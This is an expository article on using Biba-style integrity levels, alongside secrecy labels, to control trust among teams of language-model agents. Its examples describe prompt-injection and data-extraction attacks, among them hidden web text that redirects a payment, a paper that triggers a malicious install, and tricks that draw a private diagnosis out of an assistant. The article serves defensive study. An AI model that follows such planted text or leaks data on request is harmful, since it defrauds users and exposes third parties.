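# Integrity levels instead of secrecy levels for trust between AI agents

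## Secrecy levels, integrity levels and teams of AI agents

An integrity level is a rank that records how far others may trust a piece of information or a program to influence what they do. The better-known secrecy level records how much harm disclosing the information would do and therefore who may see it. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) illustrates the difference with a payroll system, in which secrecy stops an employee from learning the boss's salary and integrity stops the employee from changing their own.

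Secrecy levels and integrity levels both come from military computing. In the 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and it paid the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, to work out how. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote MITRE's rules for secrecy, and Kenneth Biba later wrote its rules for integrity in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977).

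In 2025 and 2026 researchers returned to these rules because of software agents that run on language models. Such an agent may read a stranger's web page and then send money, and companies increasingly run agents in teams that pass their findings to one another, so someone has to decide which agent may influence which. One way is to use integrity levels, which rank the agents and their material by trust. The more trusted may influence the less trusted, but not the reverse. A trusted agent therefore may not read less trusted material, and a less trusted agent may not write to more trusted places. This protection works even if no agent recognizes an attack, but it also gets in the way of a good deal of useful work that starts from material nobody can vouch for.

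### Subjects, objects, labels and lattices

Access control models divide a system into subjects, which act, and objects, which hold information. In the 1970s a subject was a running program, and in a team of AI agents it is an agent. Files, messages and web pages are objects. Sandhu also distinguishes a subject from the human user for whom it runs. A person with a top-secret clearance can run one program at the top-secret level and another at the unclassified level, and the two programs will have different permissions. Similarly, one person's request can set several agents to work at different levels.

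A label records the secrecy or integrity level of data or of a subject. In the MITRE report, a "reference monitor" compares the labels every time a subject tries to read or write. Unauthorized subjects cannot tamper with it, and its designers must be able to prove that it applies the policy correctly.

Information with a high integrity label can still be false. In Biba's report, a subsystem has integrity if others can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behavior, whether or not that code is good. The same caution applies to language models, which can misread a request even when all their input comes from trusted sources.

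Labels also need a rule for combination, because a program that reads two files can write a third that depends on both. Denning showed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that, under a few mild assumptions, the labels form a lattice. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two labels have a lowest label at or above both, called their join, and a highest label at or below both, called their meet. A ranked list is a lattice, such as the levels unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. The join of any two of these levels is the higher one, so a document that draws on a confidential file and a secret file is secret.

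In richer lattices, some labels do not rank above or below each other. Denning imagines a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, where neither "medical" nor "financial" is above the other. A document that uses both kinds of record is labeled "medical and financial" and may flow only to places whose label includes both. The label of a mixture should also be no stricter than necessary. If medical data and financial data may each flow to a file, then a mixture of the two must be allowed to flow there too, since a program could copy them over separately and combine them in the file.

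### Two rules for secrecy and two for integrity

When a subject reads an object, information flows to the subject, and when it writes to an object, information flows to the object. One rule for reading and one for writing are enough to control how information flows through the system, at least along the channels its designers meant for communication. The Bell–LaPadula model has two such rules for secrecy, and Biba's strict integrity policy has two for integrity.

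| | Secrecy (Bell–LaPadula) | Integrity (Biba) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | No read-up: a subject may not read an object of a higher secrecy level than its own. | No read-down: a subject may not read an object of a lower integrity level than its own. |
| Writing | No write-down: a subject may not write to an object of a lower secrecy level than its own. | No write-up: a subject may not write to an object of a higher integrity level than its own. |

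No read-up needs little defense, and an example from Sandhu shows why no write-down is useful. Tom has a secret file that Dick may read and Harry, who has no clearance, may not. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry gave him, and without his knowledge the editor copies Tom's file to a place where Harry can open it. No write-down prevents this because the editor cannot write to anything unclassified while it runs at the secret level. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell (1974) derives the general rule that whatever a subject is currently writing to must rank at least as high as whatever it is reading.

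The writing rule applies to programs but not to their users. In the model, a cleared officer is trusted to write a harmless public memo, but a program may secretly serve someone else's purposes. Bell exempts particular subjects from the rule if someone first shows that they will not leak secrets.

With integrity levels, the no-write-up rule blocks direct sabotage, in which an untrusted program alters a trusted file. The no-read-down rule blocks indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program does the damage itself because it relied on bad data or ran a bad procedure. Biba's report compares direct sabotage to an assault with a knife and indirect sabotage to poison in the victim's food.

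The integrity rules are the secrecy rules with High and Low swapped. Under the secrecy rules, information may flow from Low to High but not back, so public facts may enter a secret file but secrets may not enter a public one. The integrity rules reverse this flow, since trusted material may go anywhere and untrusted material must stay at the low level. Swapping High and Low in the integrity rules turns "no read-down" into "no read-up" and "no write-up" into "no write-down", which are the two secrecy rules.

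In his report, Biba calls strict integrity the "dual" of the secrecy policy. Millen (2011) notes in *Biba Model* that, of the three policies Biba proposed, this is the one that became known by his name. Sandhu concludes that a system that can enforce either model can enforce the other once someone remaps the labels.

A system cannot use one label for both secrecy and integrity, because a subject could then read and write only objects at exactly its own level, not those above or below it. Systems usually solve this by giving everything two independent labels and allowing an access only if it passes both checks. An anonymous tip about a fraud can then be highly secret and barely trusted, while a company's published price list is open to all and, inside that company, fully trusted.

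### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a language-model agent as combining a user's task, a language model that reads content and chooses actions, and a program that calls tools on the user's behalf. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which these parts work. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Only the program can run the call, and a reference monitor can check the call when the program decides whether to run it. If the call runs, the program appends the result to the conversation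 and queries the model again, until the model produces a final answer.

A model's context is everything it receives as input at one step. Each message in the context has a role, which marks it as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. But the program then joins the messages into a single string, so the model receives a sentence from the user and a sentence from a stranger's web page in the same stream of text. Unlike a conventional program, which keeps its code separate from its data, a language model chooses its next action from the whole context, including tool results. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) identifies this lack of separation as the root cause of prompt injection.

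In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them. Suppose a user asks an agent with command-line access to summarize recent news. The agent's search returns a page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to delete all the user's files, and the agent deletes them. The attacker needs no access to the computer. In Biba's terms, the agent, a subject with the power to delete files, has "read down", meaning that it has read material with a lower integrity level than its own.

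Developers can train models to resist such text, or filter it out beforehand. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) object in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that these defenses generally rely on learned behavior and give no hard guarantee. *APPA* (2026), a system that labels the data agents handle, assumes that the model may propose any tool call, whether because of an attack or its own error. Under that assumption, the rules have to be kept outside the model, as they were kept outside Dick's text editor.

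An attack does not need to include an instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. The agent follows the user's plan step by step and pays the wrong party. Integrity rules cover this case too, because they restrict every kind of influence untrusted material might have instead of trying to pick out text that looks like a command.

In a team, an orchestrator takes the user's request and hands parts of it to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues study a common arrangement in which the orchestrator calls another agent much as it would call a tool, and that agent treats the orchestrator as its user. The agent therefore gives everything in the orchestrator's request a user's authority, regardless of where the text originally came from.

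### Which way is up

Here a higher level means more trusted, and a mixture takes the lowest level among its inputs. A summary of a level 3 document and a level 0 document is therefore at level 0. Biba orders levels the same way, as does some recent work. *APPA* ranks "suspicious" below "trusted". *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' long-term memory, combines labels by taking their meet, so a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

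Many other recent papers reverse this order. Costa and colleagues put "trusted" at the bottom of the lattice and "untrusted" at the top, and give a mixture the join of its parts' labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) and *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command shell for agents, do the same. These papers still call trusted data "high integrity", though it is at the low end of their order, so it helps to check each paper's direction before comparing them.

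The two conventions are equivalent. With four levels, from 0 to 3, level n in one is level 3 − n in the other. In the numbering used here, mixing levels 3 and 0 gives min(3, 0) = 0, the least trusted level. In the inverted numbering, the same items have levels 0 and 3, and mixing them gives max(0, 3) = 3, again the least trusted level. In general, min(a, b) = 3 − max(3 − a, 3 − b). The inverted order is convenient because the secrecy and integrity labels both move up when data mix, so a system can treat the pair as one label in one lattice and apply a single operation to it.

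### A purchasing team

The running example is a team of five agents. A user at a company asks the team to find the cheapest 40 chairs and order them if the total is under $6,000 ($150 a chair). The orchestrator plans the work, the payments agent places and pays for orders, and the other three agents gather information.

| Integrity level | Material | Agents at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The user's instructions | Planner, payments agent |
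| 2 | Company records | Records agent |
| 1 | Documents from known suppliers | Supplier agent |
| 0 | The open web | Web agent |

All five agents might run on the same language model. The web agent is at level 0 because of what it reads, so a more capable model in its place would also be at level 0.

Agents can pass work down these levels without trouble. The planner may write a description of the chairs for the web agent, which may read it and anything else its secrecy label allows. The records agent may read the user's request and the company's list of past purchases, but not suppliers' quotations. It may leave notes for the supplier agent and the web agent, but it may not write to anything at level 3.

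Prices have to move the other way, from the web agent to the planner and the payments agent. Suppose the web agent finds a chair for $120, so that 40 would cost $4,800, well under the limit. It can write this down only at level 0, and neither the planner nor the payments agent may read anything below level 3. Having another agent compare the user's limit (level 3), the company's records (level 2), a supplier's quotation (level 1) and the web price (level 0) doesn't help, because the comparison gets the lowest of these levels, which is 0. The strict rules therefore prevent a web page from causing the payments agent to buy something, but they also keep web prices from that agent, even though the user's own instruction makes the order depend on the price.

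## What secrecy rules leave unprotected

The strict integrity rules keep a stranger's web page away from the agent that pays for the chairs, but the secrecy rules do not. Suppose the company labels everything by secrecy alone. The web is public, while the company's records, the suppliers' quotations and the bank details are confidential. The web agent works at the public level and the other four agents at the confidential level. The user gives the web agent a description of the chairs that contains nothing confidential.

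An attacker has put up a page that offers the chairs at $120. The attacker has also added text that a person would not notice, which states that the buyer's company has already approved this seller and should pay into a certain account.

| Step | Secrecy rules | Integrity rules |
|---|---|---|
| The web agent reads the attacker's page. | Allowed, since both are public | Allowed, since both are at level 0 |
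| The web agent writes a note about the offer. | Allowed, since the note is public | Allowed, since the note is at level 0 |
| The planner reads the note. | Allowed, since a confidential agent may read public material | Blocked, since the planner is at level 3 |
| The planner tells the payments agent to buy. | Allowed, since both are confidential | Not reached |
| The payments agent sends a payment order to the company's bank. | Allowed, since the bank may see the company's account details | Not reached |

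The attacker gets the money without any secret reaching someone who should not have it. Biba's MITRE report gives the secrecy rules as two inequalities. If sl(x) is the secrecy level of x, a subject s may read an object o only if sl(o) ≤ sl(s), and may change it only if sl(s) ≤ sl(o). If public is 0 and confidential is 1, the planner may read the note because 0 ≤ 1. Any agent may likewise read any web page, because nothing ranks below public. A higher clearance only adds to what an agent may read, so even the agent with the most secrets may read text from anyone.

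The writing rule also lets an attacker tamper with the company's records. A public agent satisfies sl(s) ≤ sl(o) for every object in the company, so the web agent may write to confidential records that it may not read. If the attacker's text causes it to add a name to the list of approved suppliers, no secrecy rule prevents this, because the information is moving to a higher secrecy level. The records agent will later read the false entry and treat it as the company's own.

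An injection can also corrupt files and leak data at once, as in an example from *Flowsh*. A user asks an agent to find related work on the web and compare it with the user's project, which has a confidential design file. One paper the agent downloads contains an instruction to install a software package. The installation overwrites protected files with the attacker's code, and running the package on the design file sends that file to the attacker's server.

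The no-write-down rule would keep the design file from leaving. It might also stop the installation, since that needs a request to an outside server. But the secrecy rules would not stop an attacker who only wanted to spoil the comparison or alter the design, because neither would require the network.

### A database for everyone to read and almost no one to change

Biba argues for a separate integrity policy using the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Everyone should be able to read the database because many ordinary programs use it, but almost no one should be able to change it because logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency.

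No secrecy level lets every program read the database of routes while allowing only the most highly cleared programs to change it. If the database is at level n, programs at level n or above may read it and programs at level n or below may change it. At the lowest level, every program can read the routes, but only those with the least clearance can change them. Raising the level means fewer programs can read the routes and more can change them. At the top level, only the most highly cleared programs can read the routes, and every program on the system can overwrite them.

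Integrity levels reverse both inequalities, so if the routes are at the highest integrity level, everyone can read them and only the most trusted programs can change them. Biba makes the same point about a shared routing subroutine that any program should be able to run and critical programs must be able to rely on.

The reversed inequalities are also the reason that one rank cannot serve both purposes. Ray (2018), in *CS 556*, a set of university lecture notes, writes out the combined rules, with λ for the secrecy level and ω for the integrity level:

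- To read an object o, a subject s needs λ(o) ≤ λ(s) and ω(o) ≥ ω(s).
- To write to it, the subject needs λ(o) ≥ λ(s) and ω(o) ≤ ω(s).

If λ and ω are the same number, each line requires the subject's number to be both at least and at most the object's, and therefore equal to it. Every level would then need its own copy of the transport routes, and nobody could apply a correction made in one copy to another.

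Biba thinks a single judgment about a person can cover both secrecy and integrity, because someone who can keep a secret is unlikely to commit sabotage. This reasoning doesn't carry over to agents. The supplier agent needs clearance to read confidential quotations, but it works at integrity level 1 because outsiders wrote them, even if it runs on the same model as the payments agent.

### One number in SAFEFLOW

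*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for language-model agents that is meant to protect both secrecy and integrity. An appendix on its foundations lists two rules, no read-up and no write-down, and concludes from them that "untrusted inputs cannot taint high-assurance data". This does not follow, because both are secrecy rules, and the content of the attacker's page about chairs can reach the bank without breaking either.

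The protocol's own rules are different and give some protection for integrity. They assign each agent and each piece of information a single number, and 0 is both the most trusted and the most sensitive. An agent may read and act on information with the same number. It may also read less trusted information, but it may act on it only after a verifier, a more trusted model, approves it. It cannot see more trusted information.

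The planner could therefore read the web agent's note but not act on it without approval. This is weaker than no read-down, because once the note is in the planner's context, it is hard to be sure that it hasn't influenced a later action.

Using a single number also makes "trusted" mean the same as "secret", which is the problem with Biba's database. If the transport routes have the number 0, ordinary agents cannot see them. If they have a high number, everyone can see them, but the more trusted agents are not allowed to act on them. A company's published price list has the same problem, because everyone may read it and the company's own agents should be able to rely on it.

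Li and colleagues chose a single number because they expected that separate levels for integrity, confidentiality and availability would slow agents down and make them ask a person too often. A verifier can change the number when it obstructs a task, so the protocol can still handle the price list. But each exception depends on a language model's judgment.

### Integrity in AI data policy

AI data policy in governments and companies also seems to be mostly about confidentiality. Companies that give their staff an AI assistant often rely on sensitivity labels, which mark a document as public, internal or confidential, and on data-loss prevention software, which checks outgoing messages and uploads for protected material. Both control who receives information, so neither gives an assistant any reason to avoid a public web page, which needs no such protection. Much of the EU's General Data Protection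 Regulation (GDPR) likewise concerns who may process personal data, for what purpose and for how long.

But the law also covers corruption of data. Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR lists "integrity and confidentiality" together and requires protection of personal data against accidental loss, destruction and damage as well as unauthorized processing. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to guard, where appropriate, against data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data, and against inputs designed to make a model err. Neither article would help the purchasing team much, because the price of a chair is not personal data and an agent that buys office furniture is unlikely to count as high-risk.

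Since 2004, US federal agencies have had to rate integrity separately. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the method in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), often called FIPS 199. An agency gives each type of information three ratings, based on how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do.

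Some of its examples resemble Biba's database. Confidentiality is "not applicable" for both public information on a web server, which has a moderate integrity rating, and sensor readings at a power plant that serves a military base, which have a high one. Agencies may use "not applicable" only for confidentiality, so every type of information has at least a low integrity rating.

Biba also proposed setting an object's integrity level by how much damage sabotaging it could do. He used the level to decide who may read the object, while NIST uses its rating to decide how well to guard it.

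The two approaches therefore rate mixed information in opposite ways. In one of NIST's examples, a system for large purchases holds contract information with a moderate integrity rating and routine administrative information with a low one. The whole system gets the moderate rating, because its protection has to be good enough for the most important information it holds. Under Biba's rules, a document that draws on both kinds of information would get the low rating, because it is only as reliable as its least reliable source. An agency could rate its purchasing system "high" for integrity and still let an agent inside it read any page on the web.

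Altered data is the main subject of *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Some training datasets are lists of links to material on other people's websites. If a site's domain registration expires, an attacker can buy the domain and replace the material. The agencies estimate that an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some.

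They advise organizations to use authoritative sources where possible, log the path that data takes through a system, and attach digital signatures and cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It can show whether anyone has changed the file since, but not whether the file was trustworthy in the first place. The attacker's page about chairs would pass the check if the hidden text was already there when the hash was computed.

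For labels, the agencies advise organizations to classify data by sensitivity and, in general, to give an AI system's output the same classification as its input. This is close to the lattice rule for combining secrecy labels. They give no matching rule for integrity, under which output from untrusted input would stay untrusted.

Guidance written for agents comes closer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that a web search can bring a prompt injection into an agent's context. It also describes a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments.

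The agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. They also advise that agents "should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions". This is the closest any of these documents comes to a "no read-down" rule, but it relies on the agent's judgment, which the attacker is trying to influence.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which untrusted data can mislead an agent. In "attribution confusion", the agent mistakes an attacker's text for the user's instructions. In "judgment manipulation", the agent knows the text is not the user's instructions, but the text still distorts its decision. For example, an agent reviewing a research paper has to read it, and the paper may contain material meant to win a better verdict. Advising an agent to consider how much a source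 deserves trust may help with attribution confusion, but it helps less with judgment manipulation, because the agent weighs the source after reading material that may have been written to sway it.

These laws and guidelines are therefore not mostly about confidentiality. A more accurate criticism is that none of them specifies which sources an agent with a given power may read while it works.

### Schneier's case for putting integrity first

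In *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the computer security writer Bruce Schneier argues that integrity should come first. Most attacks on AI systems, Schneier writes, are attacks on integrity. For example, small stickers on a road sign can make a driverless car misread it, and an assistant may follow instructions hidden in a document. In both cases, the model cannot tell legitimate data from malicious input. Schneier concludes that for anyone building an AI system, "integrity is your biggest security problem".

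A longer essay on the same blog, *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, adds a historical argument. In the 1990s the main task was to put information online, so availability came first. Confidentiality took priority once social media and online shopping made personal data valuable. Agents now carry out financial transactions and operate infrastructure with less human oversight, so a corrupted input can lead directly to a harmful action. An autonomous system may also miss signs of bad data that a person would sometimes notice, and make the damage worse.

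Neither essay counts attacks, so the word "most" rests on examples. The claim also owes something to a broad definition, under which any failure to keep data correct is an integrity failure, even an honest mistake. The longer essay's list of such failures includes the Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds and NASA's expected newton-seconds. Integrity levels would not have saved it, because NASA had every reason to put its own contractor at a high level. The list also includes a bug that showed ChatGPT users other people's conversations, which is more naturally a breach of confidentiality. (The essay's "contextual integrity" is, despite its name, a theory of privacy, about whether a flow of information suits its context.)

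Biba's rules deal with a narrower problem, the influence of less trusted material on more trusted agents. Schneier's argument is stronger here. A prompt injection has to corrupt an agent's decision before it can do anything else, including stealing data.

### Leaks that integrity rules allow

Integrity labels alone do not stop leaks, because the integrity rules let trusted material go anywhere. The planner may tell the web agent that the user will pay up to $150 a chair. The web agent may repeat this to a seller, who then has little reason to offer the chair for $120. This leak can happen without an attacker if the planner makes a mistake, and *Flowsh* lists both model mistakes and prompt injection as causes of leaks.

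An outsider can also get secrets by asking in the right way. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that hold private information and handle messages from other people. In one scenario, an assistant knows a man's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife wants it. The assistant has instructions to check identity and get consent whenever someone requests information.

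The ex-wife therefore shares a page with a blank section for the assistant's professional notes instead of making a request, and the assistant fills it in as if this were ordinary collaboration. Another attack is a request to clean up a list of true and false entries about the man. The assistant deletes the false entries, which reveals that the remaining ones are true.

Three attacks of this kind extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for earlier attacks on the same defense. None of the three used prompt injection. The integrity rules would permit the leak because an assistant at the lowest integrity level may read both the ex-wife's message, which is at its own level, and the diagnosis, which is at a higher level, and may write to the shared page.

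Shim and colleagues then built a defense called FlowSeal, which labels private records by owner and uses code outside the agent to check every outgoing message. A separate model call, which does not see the conversation, compares the message with the protected records. FlowSeal cut the leak rate for the shared-page attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the earlier defenses. These results support a separate secrecy check, even for messages that the integrity rules allow.

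### A combined rule for outgoing data

Secrecy rules and integrity rules each prevent problems that the other allows, so systems such as *Flowsh* use both kinds of label and check two conditions. For integrity, only trusted sources may have influenced the decision to act, so the agent's context and all the relevant arguments of the tool call must be labeled trusted. For confidentiality, everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it.

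For the second condition, the secrecy label can be a list of permitted readers. When an agent combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one file, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

Requiring both conditions for every outgoing message would block much legitimate work. A more permissive rule lets data leave if either the recipient is authorized or no untrusted input influenced the decision to send it. *Flowsh* calls this robust declassification. Declassification means releasing data to someone its label excludes, and it is robust here because an attacker cannot cause the release. Costa and colleagues had earlier implemented both the permissive and restrictive rules.

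| Is the recipient authorized? | Did untrusted input influence the decision? | Either condition is enough | Both conditions are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yes | Yes | Allowed | Blocked |
| No | No | Allowed | Blocked |
| No | Yes | Blocked | Blocked |

The permissive rule blocks the theft of the design file, because the attacker is not an authorized reader and the attacker's text prompted the upload. It blocks the ex-wife's shared page for the same reason. It still lets a user tell an agent to send a confidential quotation to an outside accountant, as long as the agent has not read anything untrusted first.

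The confidentiality condition also allows an agent that has read a web page to send a file to a colleague who already has permission to see it. This is not quite safe, because the message might contain a link from the page, and a request to that link could carry data to an attacker. Costa and colleagues therefore treat any message with an untrusted link as violating the condition.

However, the permissive rule does not fully answer the objection about leaks. The planner that gave away the $150 limit had read nothing untrusted, so the rule allows that release, just as it allows the quotation to go to the accountant. Under the rule, the absence of untrusted input counts as a sign that the user wants the release, but a model can make a mistake without an attacker's help. The restrictive rule would stop the planner's mistake, but also the quotation.

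The permissive rule is also unsuitable for payments. The company's bank is authorized to see every payment order, so an order to pay the attacker would satisfy the confidentiality condition and go through. If an action can do harm without disclosing anything, the integrity condition must be met even when the confidentiality condition is.

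## Three integrity policies applied to a team of agents

Biba's MITRE report sets out three mandatory integrity policies, called strict integrity, low-water mark and ring. A policy is mandatory if someone outside the system assigns the levels and nobody inside it can relax the rules. Later accounts disagree about which of the three is "the Biba model". In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), it means that a trusted model never sees untrusted content, which is strict integrity. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe a subject that may read untrusted content but drops to that content's level, which is the low-water mark. The purchasing team's planner can learn the web price of a chair under the low-water mark but not under strict integrity.

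### Observing, modifying and invoking

Biba's policies control three kinds of access. A subject observes an object if the object's contents can affect what the subject does next. It modifies an object if a later observer could notice the change. It invokes another subject by requesting a service, as when the planner gives the web agent a task. Biba counts invocation as a kind of modification, because a request changes the state of the subject that receives it.

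In the table below, s, s₁ and s₂ are subjects and o is an object. The integrity level of x is il(x), ≤ means "no higher than", and min gives the lower of two levels.

| Policy | s may observe o | s may modify o | s₁ may invoke s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | Only if il(s) ≤ il(o) | Only if il(o) ≤ il(s) | Only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) |
| Low-water mark | Always, but il(s) then becomes min(il(s), il(o)) | Only if il(o) ≤ il(s) | Only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) |
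| Ring | Always, and il(s) stays the same | Only if il(o) ≤ il(s) | Only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) |

All three policies have the same rules for modifying and invoking, and differ only in what happens when a subject reads something less trusted than itself.

For the purchasing team, strict integrity gives these permissions:

| Agent | Level | May read | May write to | May invoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 3 | Level 3 | Levels 0 to 3 | All the other agents |
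| Payments agent | 3 | Level 3 | Levels 0 to 3 | All the other agents |
| Records agent | 2 | Levels 2 and 3 | Levels 0 to 2 | Supplier agent, web agent |
| Supplier agent | 1 | Levels 1 to 3 | Levels 0 and 1 | Web agent |
| Web agent | 0 | Levels 0 to 3 | Level 0 | None of the others |

The other two policies let every agent read everything. The columns for writing and invoking still apply, although under the low-water mark an agent's permissions shrink as its level falls.

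Under the invocation rule, a subject can make an ordinary subroutine call only to another subject at the same integrity level. Biba builds such a call out of two invocations. The caller wakes the other subject and waits, and the other subject wakes the caller when it has finished. Each must therefore have permission to invoke the other, which requires both il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) and il(s₁) ≤ il(s₂). Of the team's ten pairs of agents, only the planner and the payments agent are at the same level, so only they can call each other this way.

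Orchestrators usually call other agents in this way. Under Biba's rules, the planner has to leave a task for the web agent and check later for a note, if the policy lets it read the note. Biba adds that in general the invoking subject should not learn whether its request succeeded. Even the message "no chairs found" would be information from level 0.

### Strict integrity

Under strict integrity, the planner may send the web agent a description of the chairs but may not read the note that comes back, because reading it would require 3 ≤ 0.

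The planner cannot read the company's records either, since they are at level 2, so it cannot check what the company paid for chairs last year or which suppliers it has approved. The payments agent cannot read them either. If the bank details and the delivery address are in those records, the user has to type them in. The company could raise the records to level 3, but then the records agent, at level 2, could no longer update them.

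The rule would still apply to a shared mailbox. In Biba's version for Multics, a time-sharing operating system, one mailbox can hold messages at several levels. A program may post messages at its own level or lower and take out only messages at its own level or higher. The whole purchasing team could use such a mailbox, but the planner could collect only messages at level 3.

A purchase does work if the user writes "order 40 of this chair from this supplier at $150 each" and includes the payment details, because the planner and the payments agent then have all they need at level 3. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* calls such tasks data-independent, because the agent can solve them without reading untrusted content. But an agent that operates a computer through its screen has trouble even with simple tasks, because the screen mixes trusted buttons with text from strangers, and treating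 all of it as untrusted would protect the agent but make it useless.

Biba had warned of this kind of mismatch. If a policy distinguishes between parts of a file and the mechanism can only open or close the whole file, the mechanism cannot enforce the policy.

The restrictions of strict integrity guarantee that information passing through the team can never end up at a higher integrity level than the one it started from. Biba defines an information transfer path as a series of objects o₁, o₂, …, oₙ₊₁ and a series of subjects s₁, …, sₙ, where each subject sᵢ observes oᵢ and modifies oᵢ₊₁. For example, the web agent might read a page and write a note, and the supplier agent might read the note and write a comparison. The theorem is that if such a path exists under strict integrity, then il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁).

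The proof takes three steps:

1. Subject sᵢ observed oᵢ, so il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ).
2. The same subject modified oᵢ₊₁, so il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ).
3. Together these give il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(oᵢ). Every step along the path therefore stays at the same level or goes down, and a series of such steps cannot end above its start.

In the example, the path stops at the supplier agent, which is at level 1 and may not read a level 0 note. Biba's definition covers only objects, but adding invocations to the path would not change the result, because they too can only go to the same level or a lower one.

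The proof does not depend on how many agents are between the web page and the payment, how well they reason or how persuasive the page is. This matters because protecting each agent separately does not protect the team. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three individually protected agents and found that text an attacker had planted in a database still passed through the orchestrator and changed what a notification agent did.

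The theorem depends on the labels being correct. If someone files a supplier's brochure at level 3 by mistake, the planner may read it and act on it, and no step breaks a rule. The theorem also covers only the accesses that the reference monitor controls.

Biba recommended strict integrity over the other two policies because it gave the most protection that was practical and was simple enough to understand and enforce. He also expected it to be too cumbersome for some environments.

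### Low-water mark

Under the low-water mark policy, the planner may read the web agent's note, but doing so lowers the planner's level to min(3, 0) = 0. The planner now has the price of 40 chairs, $4,800, but cannot send it to the payments agent, because a level 0 subject may not invoke a level 3 subject. The purchase fails one step later than under strict integrity.

The guarantee about transfer paths still holds. The proof is the same, except that il(sᵢ) now stands for the subject's level after it has read oᵢ. Biba assumes that each subject on the path reads before it writes. If a subject writes first, what it writes cannot contain anything it reads later.

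For this reason, the order of steps matters. Suppose the user also asks for printer paper from a named supplier at a fixed price. The planner can buy the paper and then look up chairs, but if it looks up chairs first, it can no longer buy the paper, even though the web page has nothing to do with paper.

The order also matters when the planner only gathers information. It keeps the most options if it reads the most trusted material first:

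| What the planner has read | Its level | Agents it may still invoke |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions | 3 | Payments, records, supplier, web |
| Then the company's records | 2 | Records, supplier, web |
| Then a supplier's quotation | 1 | Supplier, web |
| Then the web agent's note | 0 | Web |

If the planner read the web agent's note first, it would go straight to the bottom row. It ends at level 0 whatever order it reads in, since the lowest of a set of numbers is the same in any order. But if it starts with the company's records, it can still ask the records agent a follow-up question before it moves on.

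When an orchestrator drops to a lower integrity level, the rest of the team tends to drop too. At level 0, the planner can write only level 0 notes. The records agent may read one of these notes to find out what to do next, but it then drops to level 0 and can no longer correct the company's records. The payments agent may read the planner's order for chairs, but it then also drops to level 0 and can no longer issue a level 3 payment order. One note about a web page can therefore leave all five agents at level 0, where none of them can issue the payment order.

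An agent can also lose permissions without reading anything from a lower rank. Biba's full integrity levels combine a rank with a set of compartments, such as logistics or budget control. Under the low-water-mark policy, an agent that reads a document moves to the meet of their two levels, which has the lower of the two ranks and only the compartments they share. If a top-ranked agent trusted for both logistics and budgets reads a top-ranked document labeled only for budgets, it keeps its rank but may no longer change logistics files.

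Biba wrote that the low-water mark policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a subject can sabotage its own work by reading lower-integrity data. Under strict integrity, a refused read leaves the subject's level unchanged. Under the low-water mark, a subject whose level has dropped can regain it only if someone reinitializes the subject. For an agent, this means restarting with an empty context, so the planner would no longer have the price.

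The monitor cannot safely lower the level of only the sentences that came from the web and leave the agent at level 3. *Kairos* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions at the boundary with the outside world, explains that data passes through the model and its private state, where the monitor cannot see what happens to it. The monitor therefore has to assume that everything in the context may have influenced everything the agent produces.

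Restarting an agent does not always clean it, either. If the new planner loads a memory that the old one wrote after reading the page, the page can influence the new planner too. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory system for agents, gives each derived memory the lowest authority among its inputs and identifies this rule as Biba's low-water mark. It also has to handle saved checkpoints, which can restore old memories along with the rest of an agent's state.

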